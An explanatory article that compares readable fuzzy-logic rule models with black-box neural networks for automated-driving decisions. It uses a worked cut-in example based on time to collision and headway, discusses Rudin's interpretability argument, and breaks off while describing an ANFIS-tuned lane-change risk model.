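# Rule-based models in plain words for safety-critical driving decisions, and the case for them over black-box networks

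## How a driving model built from words works

A linguistic model is a computer model that grades its inputs and outputs with words such as "short" or "high" and links those words by if-then rules. For example, a driving rule might be "if the time to collision is short and the gap is small, then the risk is high." Engineers have controlled machines with such rules since the 1970s. Some now want to use rules instead of a deep neural network for a car's safety-critical decisions, because a person can see afterwards which rule applied and why. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, already contains a driver model of this type.

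A car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when another car, travelling at 20 m/s, cuts in 20 m ahead of it. How dangerous is that, and should the first car brake? This hypothetical scene is enough to show every step of a linguistic model, though the arithmetic is an illustration, not a test result.

### From sensors to steering

For more than two decades, most developers of automated cars have split driving into a chain of separate programs. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe the classical version in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. Cameras, radar and laser scanners collect raw data, and a localisation step works out where the car is on a map. Perception software then detects the objects around the car, classifies them, and estimates their positions and velocities. Prediction software forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. The planner chooses the car's own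 path and speed, and a control layer turns the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. In the cut-in scene, the perception software detects a car in the same lane, 20 m ahead, moving at 20 m/s. The prediction software forecasts whether that car will hold its speed, and the planner decides whether to slow down.

The chain of programs is easy to debug because engineers can test or replace one program at a time. But Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe the connections between the programs as brittle. A perception program's high score for detecting objects may have little to do with good planning, and the planner works from a simplified and sometimes delayed summary of what the sensors recorded. Traffic is also so varied that engineers can spend years adding rules for rare situations without covering them all, as Nebot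 and Berrio Perez point out.

An end-to-end system replaces the chain with a trained network that maps sensor data to a path or to controls, with no hand-written decision steps in between. Engineers train the whole network on one driving objective, so an error in the final output leads to adjustments in even the earliest stages. ALVINN, a neural network that predates modern deep learning, already turned images of the road into steering commands, but the scale has since changed. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, developers commonly train such networks in two stages, first to imitate recorded human driving and then, by reinforcement learning, to earn rewards for such things as wider safety margins. The developers choose the data and the rewards, but they do not write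 rules for situations such as another car cutting in.

Many of these networks have internal structure, such as maps of the scene or lists of nearby objects. Guan and colleagues call a system end-to-end when training adjusts all of these parts to suit the final driving behaviour. An engineer may therefore find a layer that marks other vehicles but not the step that turned "20 m ahead" into "brake".

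### Black boxes, readable models and explanations after the fact

A black box is a model whose outputs people can see but whose reasoning they cannot follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) attributes this either to a function too complicated for anyone to understand or to an owner who keeps the function secret. Deep networks tend to be black boxes for the first reason, so publishing all their parameters would not let people follow their reasoning.

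*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) gives two reasons why black-box driving networks are hard to interpret. First, they merge perception, prediction and planning, which removes the interfaces where engineers used to test each part. Second, networks learn more features than they have dimensions to hold them in, so a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated features. Engineers therefore can't read a single concept from one neuron's value. This makes it hard for developers to find and fix the cause when a car does something unexpected, which *A Survey of Autonomous Vehicle Behaviors* (Xia and Chen, 2024) singles out as an obstacle to commercial use.

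Researchers can partly interpret black-box driving networks. Motzkus and Bernhard fitted two of them with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that re-expresses the tangled internal values as features, only a few of which are active at a time. Several features responded to a car ahead, and they differed by the car's distance, type and even colour. Some of the same features also influenced the network's score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because a car close in front often means a junction. Driving scores improved when the researchers switched off features associated with errors, which is useful evidence about causes. But the method does not guarantee that every feature has a clear meaning, and the researchers consider a complete dictionary of features generally out of reach.

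An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its actual computation. Rudin holds that no single definition of interpretability fits every field, but the usual method is to restrict the model's form, for example to a few variables, because people can handle only about seven things at once. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that comes from outside the computation that made it. Its quality depends on its faithfulness, or how closely it matches what caused the decision. Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would be an equivalent model and nobody would need the black box.

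In driving, a common post-hoc explanation is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a camera image that supposedly mattered to the network's decision. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites a test in which researchers scrambled a network's weights and many of the maps did not change. A map that stays the same after the network loses what it learned cannot reliably show how the network used that knowledge. In the cut-in scene, even a good map might highlight the other car's bumper without showing whether the network treated that car as too close, too slow, or a hint of a red light. Whether designers should therefore prefer interpretable models altogether is a separate and contested question.

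### Two measurements of danger

The rules in the example need two quantities. The first is time to collision, or TTC:

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed = 20 m ÷ (25 − 20) m/s = 4 s

According to *New Algorithms for Computing the Time-to-Collision in Freeway Traffic Simulation Models*, Hayward, who first suggested time-to-collision (TTC), assumed that both vehicles keep their present speed and stay on the same path. Zu, Cai and Li (2026) list the conditions in *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions*. The follower must be closing in, or TTC is infinite. The relative speed must stay constant, the vehicles must be on the same path, and there must be a gap between them.

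Each condition can fail in an ordinary cut-in. If the driver who cut in immediately brakes at 4 m/s², the cars collide after about 2.2 seconds instead of 4. And while that car is still halfway across the lane marking, the formula can't be applied unless another part of the system has already decided that the car counts as "ahead". *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of danger measures, defines TTC more generally as the earliest moment at which two road users would collide under a chosen model of their motion. Constant speed is the simplest such model. According to the review, TTC becomes much less valid at intersections under most motion models.

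TTC also doesn't measure how hard a driver needs to brake. If the car ahead holds a steady speed, the braking needed to avoid contact is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap. In the scene, that is about 0.6 m/s², a gentle slowing. A car 80 m behind another and closing at 20 m/s also has a TTC of 4 seconds, but it needs to brake at 2.5 m/s².

The second quantity is time headway:

Time headway = gap ÷ follower's own speed = 20 m ÷ 25 m/s = 0.8 s

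Headway is the time the follower takes to reach the place where the leader is now. It ignores the leader's motion, which *Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data* (2023) counts as a weakness but which is also the reason for using it. If both cars travelled at 25 m/s, 20 m apart, TTC would be infinite while headway stayed at 0.8 seconds, and the follower would still have very little time to react if the leader braked. Dikilitaş and Sayar (2026), in *Vehicle Following Distance Violation Detection with City Surveillance Cameras*, cite the researcher Vogel's distinction that a short headway indicates a potential danger, while a small TTC indicates that an actual conflict is approaching. Legal rules about following distance mostly concern headway. One common form requires a gap in metres of at least half the speed in km/h, which amounts to 1.8 seconds.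 At 90 km/h that means 45 m, so the car in the scene has less than half the required gap, through no fault of its driver.

### Words with degrees

Most drivers would call a headway of 0.8 seconds short, but 1.1 seconds is less clear. No single point on the scale separates short from ample, and fuzzy sets address this problem. A fuzzy set is a category to which a value can belong partly, to a degree between 0 and 1. *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems* (Zadeh, 1973) illustrates this with the word "several". Among the whole numbers from 1 to 10, 5 and 6 belong to "several" fully, 4 and 7 to degree 0.8, 3 and 8 to degree 0.5, and the rest not at all. The curve or list that gives these degrees is called the membership function.

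Zadeh used the term "linguistic variable" for a variable whose values are words or phrases. Height is a linguistic variable when its values are "tall", "not tall" and "very tall" instead of numbers of centimetres. Fuzzy if-then statements connect these variables, such as "if x is small, then y is large". Zadeh intended the method mainly for economics, psychology, management and other human affairs, because he thought precise statements about very complex systems tend to lose their significance. Engineers soon applied the method to machinery. *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (Lee, 1990) lists fuzzy control of a steam engine by Mamdani and Assilian in 1974 and of a cement kiln in 1977.

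In *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?*, Marcano, Tango and colleagues (2022) built a system that shares the steering with a human driver during overtaking. It grades the car's position as right, border or left, the driver's intention as away, stay or return, and the distance to an oncoming vehicle as far or close. It uses these grades to set how strongly the automation may steer, from "manual" through "assistance" to "override". They chose fuzzy logic partly because they consider deep learning "a kind of black box".

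The words carry no fixed meaning of their own. TU Delft's *Knowledge-Based Control Systems*, a textbook, is explicit that nobody can define "low" or "high" universally; a designer sets the curves for the task, from expertise, from experiment or from data. For the cut-in scene, let "critical" TTC have degree 1 at 2 seconds or less and fall in a straight line to 0 at 5 seconds. Let "short" headway have degree 1 at 0.5 seconds or less and fall to 0 at 1.5 seconds. "Adequate" TTC and "ample" headway are the complements, that is, 1 minus the other degree. Then:

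- A TTC of 4 s is critical to degree (5 − 4) ÷ (5 − 2) = 0.33, and adequate to degree 0.67.
- A headway of 0.8 s is short to degree (1.5 − 0.8) ÷ (1.5 − 0.5) = 0.70, and ample to degree 0.30.

A degree of 0.33 means that 4 seconds fits this designer's idea of "critical" about a third of the way. These degrees are not probabilities, so 0.33 does not mean a one-in-three chance of a crash. Another designer would draw the curves differently. Zu and colleagues let "low" headway run up to 0.8 seconds and "medium" from 0.6 to 1.8, which puts the car in the scene at the edge of "low".

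### From rules to a number

A fuzzy model must combine rules that each hold partly. The two common methods differ in what follows the word "then" in each rule.

In Mamdani inference, the conclusion of a rule is itself a fuzzy set, such as "risk is high". The computer works out the degree to which each rule's conditions hold and cuts off that rule's output set at that height. It then overlays the truncated sets and takes the centre of gravity of the resulting shape as the answer. A TU Delft example uses three rules for a gas burner: too little oxygen gives low heat, the right amount gives high heat, and too much gives low heat again. For an oxygen flow that is roughly right, the rules hold to degrees 0.2, 1 and 0.2, and the centre of gravity is at about 72 on a scale from 0 to 100.

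Takagi-Sugeno inference, which IEEE's *Takagi-Sugeno model* dates to 1985, replaces the words in each rule's conclusion with a number or a formula, such as a constant plus a fixed amount per second of headway. The answer is the average of these results, weighted by the degree to which each rule holds. This form suits proofs of stability and lets engineers estimate the formulas from data. The rules are harder for readers to question, though, because a driving instructor could dispute "risk is high" but not a line of fitted coefficients.

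In the simplest version, each rule's conclusion is one fixed number. This version is a special case of both methods, and the cut-in example uses it. TU Delft places this version in the same broad mathematical family as splines and neural networks, which all approximate a function by adding up weighted pieces. A fuzzy model is therefore readable because it has few pieces, with names that people understand, and not because of its mathematics.

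That advantage shrinks as the model grows. Two inputs with two words each need four rules to cover every combination. Three inputs with five words each need 125, and splitting them into two linked rule sets still leaves 50. But written rules can be checked mechanically in ways that a network does not allow in the same form. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) uses a medical case to describe a method for detecting missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules.

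### The cut-in, rule by rule

Here are four rules for the scene, with a risk value between 0 and 1 for each. "And" means multiplication of the two degrees.

| Rule | Degree to which it holds | Risk value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| If TTC is critical and headway is short | 0.33 × 0.70 = 0.23 | 1.0 | 0.233 |
| If TTC is critical and headway is ample | 0.33 × 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.060 |
| If TTC is adequate and headway is short | 0.67 × 0.70 = 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.233 |
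| If TTC is adequate and headway is ample | 0.67 × 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.55 |

The weighted risk is about 0.55. Many designers calculate "and" by taking the smaller of the two degrees instead of multiplying them. The four degrees then become 0.33, 0.30, 0.67 and 0.30, and their weighted average is 0.548, which is almost the same.

The car's log would show a reviewer a trace like this. The gap is 20 m, the car's own speed is 25 m/s, and the other car's speed is 20 m/s. The time to collision is 4 s, which is critical to degree 0.33, and the headway is 0.8 s, which is short to degree 0.70. The strongest rule, for an adequate time to collision and a short headway, applies at 0.47. The computed risk is 0.55. Because the trace is the calculation itself, it is faithful to how the model computed the risk.

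The reviewer can also disagree with it precisely. Someone who thinks "critical" should begin at 6 seconds rather than 5 can redo the calculation in a minute and get 0.63. With these risk values, the model reduces to risk = 0.1 + 0.5 × (degree of critical) + 0.4 × (degree of short). The two dangers add up, with no extra penalty when both occur together. A safety engineer might well think that wrong. If it is a flaw, the engineer can find it before the car is driven and correct it by lowering the risk value of 0.6 or 0.5.

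Suppose the car instead used a single cut-off and braked whenever TTC was below 4 seconds. It would not brake at a gap of 20.1 m, where the TTC is 4.02 seconds, but it would at 19.9 m, where the TTC is 3.98 seconds. Over the same 20 centimetres, the fuzzy risk rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. A system with hard limits can also switch back and forth between two decisions as a measurement wavers around the limit, a fault that Zu and colleagues call chattering.

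A single cut-off is even easier to read than four rules. If the car brakes whenever the fuzzy risk exceeds 0.5, the decision still flips suddenly, at a gap of about 20.9 m. The gradual scale helps only when the response is also gradual, for example when the braking force rises with the risk.

### Where the gaps and speeds come from

All of this arithmetic starts from three measured numbers, which in most cars come from a neural network. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the classical set-up as AI-based perception followed by rule-based planning. In such a car, the readable rules take their inputs from a network that people can't read.

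Dikilitaş and Sayar used a neural detector to measure traffic from a fixed roadside camera. In the best configuration, the average error was 1.04 km/h for speed, 0.057 seconds for headway and 1.14 m for spacing. These figures transfer only loosely to measurements from a moving car, which is a different task. Even errors this small matter for TTC, which divides by the difference between two speeds. If the estimate of the other car's speed is off by 1.04 km/h in either direction, TTC in the cut-in scene lies anywhere between 3.8 and 4.2 seconds and the fuzzy risk between 0.51 and 0.58. The cut-off rule would brake at one end of that range and not at the other. Dikilitaş and Sayar recommend that an enforcement system leave decisions close to a limit undecided, but a car has to either brake or not brake.

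A missed detection is much worse than a small error. If perception misses the car that cut in, there is no gap to measure, so TTC is infinite, headway is as ample as it can be, the fourth rule holds to degree 1, and the risk comes out at 0.1. Every line of the trace would be correct arithmetic on a false input. A reviewer could see at once that no car was passed to the rules, and would know to look for the fault in perception. The reviewer could not tell from the rules why the network missed the car.

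## The argument for readable models and the main objections

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in a 2019 journal paper. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build an interpretable model from the start instead of building a black box and explaining it afterwards. The paper's examples come from bail, parole, medicine and credit, not driving.

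### Rudin's argument

The first argument for readable models is that post-hoc explanations of black boxes are unreliable. If an explanation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which. Even an explanation that always predicts the black box's output can give the wrong reason for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether police will arrest a defendant again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS, found that the imitation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so an imitation could use race even if COMPAS did not.

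Errors are also harder to find in opaque models. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of completed surveys contain at least one error. In another of Rudin's examples, a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest x-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and described the x-ray machine, not the patient. Rudin concedes that a post-hoc explanation could also have exposed that mistake.

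But an explanation also gives developers a second model to debug. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes such a bug in its use of LIME, a popular tool that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. The researchers first read the most obvious field of LIME's output, which was the wrong one, and this reversed every explanation. They caught the mistake during development and wrote an automatic test to prevent it from recurring.

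Rudin's third premise is that people usually assume, without evidence, that readable models are less accurate. The US defence research agency DARPA published a well-known diagram in which accuracy falls as explainability rises, but its axes have no numbers and it isn't based on data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results, noticing problems in the data and correcting them. In Florida court data, a three-rule model was about as accurate as COMPAS. The three-rule model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

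Rudin explains why simple models do so well by appealing to the Rashomon set, the set of all models that fit the data about equally well. Because data are finite, many quite different models can fit them, and a large and varied set probably includes a simple one. However, such a model is not guaranteed to exist, and finding one can be computationally hard.

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid deploying a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require developers of black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

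### Which premises hold for driving

The point about explanations applies equally to cars, because it doesn't depend on the kind of data. A display showing "slowing for the car ahead" could match the car's braking on nearly every trip even if the network was reacting to something else.

The point about hidden errors applies in part. Cars don't rely on 130 typed survey answers, but the driving networks that Motzkus and Bernhard examined had a problem closely resembling the x-ray network's, since features for a car in front also affected the score for traffic lights. Rudin's supporting argument about combining a score with other information hardly applies. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to combine that fact with the score, which is difficult when the score is opaque. In the cut-in scene, with 4 seconds to a collision, nobody has time to combine the computer's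 risk estimate with anything else.

The accuracy premise is the hardest to transfer to driving. Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters much more for raw pixels and sound, and a car's cameras produce raw pixels. The planner, however, receives measurements such as a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, which are much like the data in Rudin's tables. The premise could therefore hold for the planner even if it fails for perception.

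Findings about models of reoffending may not carry over to driving, for two reasons. A model of reoffending makes one prediction per person, whereas a planner makes many decisions a second, and each one changes the situation it faces next. A short table of gaps and speeds also leaves out anything the perception software has no category for, such as the slight drift of a car whose driver is about to change lanes. An end-to-end network can use such cues if they help.

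For images, Rudin offers a different kind of readable model, the prototype network, which classifies a photograph of a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. It might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples. The network actually computes its classification from the weighted similarities, and these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes from which researchers derived them. But the network also learns its measure of similarity, so a person can see which two patches it matched but not entirely why it treats them as alike.

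### Whether readability costs accuracy

Researchers still disagree about whether more accurate models tend to be less interpretable. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, repeats the traditional view that they are. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the trade-off contentious and mentions that there is no objective measure of interpretability. Without one, it is difficult to show that interpretability falls as accuracy rises.

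Credit scoring provides some of the best evidence for Rudin's side. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) revisits an old exchange between the statistician Leo Breiman, who thought that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. Hoadley found that models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on test data. Additive models, which add up one curve per input, did slightly better than black boxes, possibly because they were easier to troubleshoot.

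In other comparisons, readable models lose little or no accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a test on 16 classification tasks from the drug industry, in which opaque combinations of models were only slightly more accurate than decision trees and rule lists. It also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off. But that study also didn't find interpretable models inherently easier to explain, so it doesn't fully support either side.

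The 2026 evaluation that uncovered the LIME bug provides some evidence against Rudin's position. The black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The researchers also built a predictor from the black box's explanations, and it did nearly as well as the black box. They conclude that an accurate black box with explanations keeps the accuracy and loses little of what a readable model would have shown. The result is good evidence that explanations can preserve predictive information. It doesn't answer Rudin's point about COMPAS, though, because an explanation can predict a model's output well while misidentifying what caused it.

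*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) suggests that the real trade-off is between interpretability and labour. A readable model can match a black box, but only if specialists build a great deal of knowledge into it. Rudin agrees that this takes effort but replies that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. That reply is convincing for a score with a few dozen inputs, but less so for driving, because traffic produces so many rare situations. *Transparent AI* (2025) predicts a larger accuracy gap where data have many dimensions or subtle patterns, and camera images of traffic have both.

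A more basic objection is that people should use whatever produces the best results. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites the argument that doctors must use the technology with the best average health outcomes, even if it is opaque. The same argument would favour a black-box car that crashed less often. Rudin's proposed rule would allow such a car, because it bans black boxes only where a readable model performs as well. The two sides therefore disagree less about principle than about who must supply the evidence, and only measured comparisons of driving can show whether the black box is better.

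### Five benefits that supporters claim

Supporters of readable driving models promise several different things, and a model can deliver some of them without the others.

Finding faults before release requires a model that a person can survey as a whole, since the fault may lie in a situation that nobody has tested. In the four-rule model of the cut-in, an engineer could see from the rules alone that the model simply adds the two dangers together. Explanations of individual decisions cover only the decisions that someone thought to ask about. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (Iberraken and Adouane, 2023) describes the black-box problem as the main reason AI has difficulty with functional safety, the engineering discipline of keeping malfunctions from causing harm.

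A computer can check a planned path against every rule if the rules are precise, whether or not they are easy to read. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes how researchers translated German rules on safe distance and overtaking into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. Software can then check whether a path obeys all the translated rules, even if a black-box network planned it, so this benefit doesn't require a readable planner.

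To reconstruct a crash, an investigator needs a faithful account of one decision and a recording of the inputs at that moment. The model as a whole can be large. Rudin gives the example of a lender that refuses a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds. The lender only has to show the applicant the condition that applied. If a car braked under a similar rule, one condition would explain why. But failures to brake are often the cases that matter most, and to explain one, the investigator would have to confirm that every one of the several hundred conditions was false.

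**Assigning liability.** Manas and colleagues want cars to give legally defensible reasons for manoeuvres such as overtaking or yielding, particularly after an accident. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes accountability from merely providing information, because accountability requires that people can question and challenge the reasoning. A rule trace helps because someone chose each number in the rules. If "critical" time to collision begins at 5 seconds, a court can ask the manufacturer why. With a trained network, a court can still ask who chose the training data, but it is much harder to connect that choice to one late braking manoeuvre.

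Trust depends on what passengers and the public understand and believe, so an explanation that misrepresents how the model works can earn it too. Rudin shows saliency maps that look essentially the same whether they are meant to explain why an image shows a husky or a flute. Researchers who present only the map for the correct answer give viewers confidence that the map doesn't justify. Trust helps passengers only if it matches the car's actual reliability, and readable rules don't ensure that.

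### Whether fuzzy rules are readable by nature

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) calls fuzzy sets and fuzzy rules "self-explanatory". Several specialists in fuzzy logic don't accept this. The standard critique is Mendel and Bonissone's *Critical Thinking About Explainable AI (XAI) for Rule-Based Fuzzy Systems* (2021). Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez cite it in *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025) when they note that the readability of the words is debatable, especially when there are many words or users don't know the vocabulary. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) reports the view that interpretability is "not an intrinsic property of fuzzy models", though people in the field often take it for granted.

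Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, distinguishes rules written by an expert from rules that an algorithm extracts from data. A small set of expert-written rules is close to what the expert had in mind, so it is reasonable to call the model understandable. Nobody wrote the extracted rules, and Hüllermeier considers such models no more interpretable than other kinds, and often less. The four cut-in rules are of the first kind, but a system for real traffic would probably need data to set at least some of its numbers.

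Researchers have tried to measure readability instead of assuming it. One scheme, which *A new algorithm for identity verification* (2016) applies to signatures, covers four things:

- the number of rules and of conditions in them
- the number of inputs and categories
- how many rules apply at the same time
- whether the categories cover every value and are easy to tell apart

The cut-in model does well on the first two, with four rules, two inputs and two categories per input. It does worse on the third because all four rules apply at once.

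Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues propose another measure. They convert a fuzzy classifier into ordinary yes-or-no rules that give exactly the same decisions, and count them. In a small example, three fuzzy rules became six ordinary ones. On a medical dataset about appendicitis, six fuzzy rules became 69, and on a dataset about vehicles, eight became 686. A decision tree for the appendicitis data needed only 13 rules and was 86% accurate, compared with 89% for the fuzzy classifier. But some fuzzy models hardly grew, including one that went from three rules to four. The number of fuzzy rules is therefore a poor guide to how complicated the decisions are.

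None of these counts shows that a person understands the model. *No silver bullet* points out that nobody has rigorously defined an interpretable model, and says a widely accepted definition is unlikely because interpretability is subjective.

### Growth in the number of rules

With eight inputs and five grades each, a complete table would have 5⁸ = 390,625 rules. Reading them at 10 seconds each would take about 1,085 hours, or roughly half a year of full-time work. Eight inputs are not many for traffic, since the gaps and speeds of just four nearby vehicles make eight. According to Hüllermeier, the number of rules grows exponentially or nearly so with the number of inputs, even when an algorithm chooses the rules instead of filling in a table.

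Designers can reply that they don't need a complete table. Hüllermeier quotes a textile expert's eight rules for predicting the colour of dyed polyester from temperature, time and dye concentration, and several of the rules omit one of these inputs. *On the interpretability of fuzzy knowledge base systems* also describes algorithms that remove redundant rules and conditions, although finding the best reduction is impractical when there are many inputs. But an incomplete list can miss cases, as the textile expert's list does for a medium temperature with a low concentration. In a car, a gap like that could be a situation in which no rule triggers braking.

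The other common reply is to arrange the rules in a hierarchy. Combining eight inputs two at a time takes seven small sets of 25 rules, or 175 rules in total. *An Exploratory Study of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems Approach in Recommendation System* (2020) compared a single large rule set for career advice with a hierarchy of four small ones. The hierarchy scored 0.4932 on an index of interpretability, against 0.0642 for the single set. Each of the four small sets also scored 0.4932 on its own, so the index apparently doesn't measure the effort of following the links between them.

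That effort can be considerable because each intermediate result needs a meaning. Hüllermeier notes that hierarchical fuzzy systems are hard to design, that few people use them in practice, and that they may make interpretability worse. *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* (2025) added post-hoc explanations to a hierarchical model so that users, not just designers, could follow it. Physics makes this easier for driving by supplying some meaningful intermediate quantities, such as time to collision. But no similar formula combines, say, a pedestrian's posture with the distance to a crossing.

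### Categories that change during training

A designer can let an algorithm adjust the membership functions to fit data. Suppose the algorithm raises the upper limit for a "critical" time to collision from 5 seconds to 9. In the cut-in scene, 4 seconds would then be critical to degree 0.71 instead of 0.33, and the risk would rise from 0.55 to 0.74. The new curve might predict danger better, but the word "critical" would still appear in the log, and a reader who took it in the ordinary sense would misunderstand the decision.

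Hüllermeier says this happens because algorithms adjust fuzzy sets to make accurate predictions, not to preserve the meaning of words, and because a few unusual data points can strongly affect the result. Stepin, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *How to Build Self-Explaining Fuzzy Systems*, agree that words without a grounded meaning can undermine a fuzzy system's explanations.

The remedy is to restrict what training may change. An expert can fix the categories so that training adjusts only the risk value in each rule. Designers can also require a strong fuzzy partition, in which the membership degrees for any value add up to 1, as "critical" and "adequate" do in the cut-in model. This keeps the categories orderly, but it would not have prevented the shift from 5 seconds to 9. Preventing that requires an explicit limit on how far each curve may move, which can reduce accuracy. In *Descriptive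 Stability of Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, Mencar and Castiello propose a further requirement that fuzzy systems learned by the same algorithm from the same phenomenon give almost the same explanations. To check this, a manufacturer could train a model repeatedly on different samples of traffic and see whether the rules stay the same.

### Rules that act together

Several rules can fire at once in a rule-based system, which complicates the common claim that people can see which rule fired. In the cut-in scene, all four rules fired. A log that named only the strongest would omit the rule for a critical time to collision and a short headway, which contributed just as much to the final risk because its risk value was twice as high. With eight inputs, each with five grades that overlap their neighbours, up to 2⁸ = 256 rules could apply at once.

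Rules that apply at the same time can also contradict each other. One of the textile expert's rules gives a high colour yield for a medium temperature and a high concentration, while another gives a medium yield for the same conditions when the dyeing time is short. Both rules then apply, and the system blends their outputs without flagging the conflict. A careful reader can find this contradiction in a few minutes, which is an advantage over a neural network, but can't tell from the rules whether the expert intended it.

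The blending also changes what a rule means. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2018), in *Mamdani Fuzzy Systems for Modelling and Simulation*, warn that an if-then rule in a Mamdani system is not a logical implication. They consider the rule "if X is large, then Y is large" on a scale from 0 to 10, where the degree of "large" rises steadily from 0 to 1. When X is 10, it is completely large, so a logical implication would require Y to be completely large too. But the system outputs the centre of gravity of the output set, 6.7, which is large only to degree 0.67. Similarly, the fuzzy rule "if the gap is very short, then brake hard" doesn't guarantee hard braking. Engineers who need a guarantee must add a separate limit that the blending cannot weaken.

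One way to avoid blending is to let the strongest rule decide alone. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues analyse this version because it is easier to interpret. Each decision then comes from one rule, but the boundary between decisions depends on which of several degrees is largest, which is how six rules can turn into 69. Letting one rule decide also brings back sudden changes of decision, which designers often use fuzzy sets to avoid.

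### Readable rules on top of unreadable perception

Readable rules can't correct perception errors, such as failing to detect a car. Manas and colleagues describe how small changes to an image can cause a network to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A planner that obeyed every traffic rule would then drive past the stop sign, and its trace would show that it had responded lawfully to a speed limit sign.

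Supporters can reply that a readable planner at least narrows the search for the fault. Iberraken and Adouane describe a system in which a neural network converts a camera image into 13 named quantities, such as the car's angle to the road and its distance from the lane marking. A simple controller calculates the driving commands from these numbers and the car's speed. If the car leaves its lane, an engineer can compare the 13 numbers with the road and see whether the network or the controller was at fault. The system was tested in a racing game, and Iberraken and Adouane think it would need further work to cope with unpredictable situations.

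Developers can also build rules into perception. Manas and colleagues report on a traffic-sign network whose training penalised answers that violated logical rules about shape and colour. It did much better than an ordinary network on deliberately altered images and about as well on normal ones. The rules make some mistakes less likely, but people still can't read how the network recognises a shape or a colour.

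## Two fuzzy risk models for lane changes and emergency braking

Engineers who build a fuzzy model for real traffic usually set its numbers by combining their own judgement with data. Zu and colleagues did this in October 2026 for a car that changes lanes by itself on a highway. The car has Level 3 automation, so it drives itself under set conditions but may ask a person to take over. An older model, for emergency braking, takes its rules from recordings of drivers who narrowly avoided a crash. Both papers contain enough detail for an outsider to recalculate some decisions, and doing so reveals problems in both.

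### Nine rules for a lane change

The lane-change model has two inputs. One is time headway. The other is braking demand, which is how hard the car behind would have to brake to match the speed of the car in front, as a fraction of g (9.81 m/s²). Each input has three grades, which makes nine rules, and each rule starts with one of five grades of risk:

| Braking demand | Low headway (0–0.8 s) | Medium headway (0.6–1.8 s) | High headway (1.5–3.5 s) |
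|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.35 g or more) | Very high | High | Medium |
| Low (up to 0.45 g) | High | Medium | Low |
| None | Medium | Low | Very low |

The grades overlap, so a headway of 0.7 seconds is partly low and partly medium. One step towards safety on either input lowers the risk by one grade, so the designers gave the two inputs equal importance. A critic can dispute a single cell. For example, a car that needs to brake at 0.4 g but has a long headway counts as a medium risk, and the recommended response is only to stay in lane and keep monitoring.

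Zu and colleagues apply the same nine rules to each of four surrounding vehicles separately, then combine the four results. This keeps the number of rules small, since a single table for all eight measurements would need 3⁸ = 6,561 rules.

### Learning the curves from data

The risk grades in the table are only starting points. In the finished model, each rule's conclusion is a Takagi-Sugeno formula that adds a constant, a multiple of the braking demand and a multiple of the headway. The nine rules have 27 coefficients in total. Another 18 numbers set the position, width and steepness of six bell-shaped membership functions.

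An adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system, or ANFIS, fits all 45 numbers to examples in two alternating steps. First it holds the membership functions fixed and solves for the coefficients that give the smallest squared error. Then it holds the coefficients fixed and shifts each membership function slightly to reduce the error, much as engineers train a neural network.

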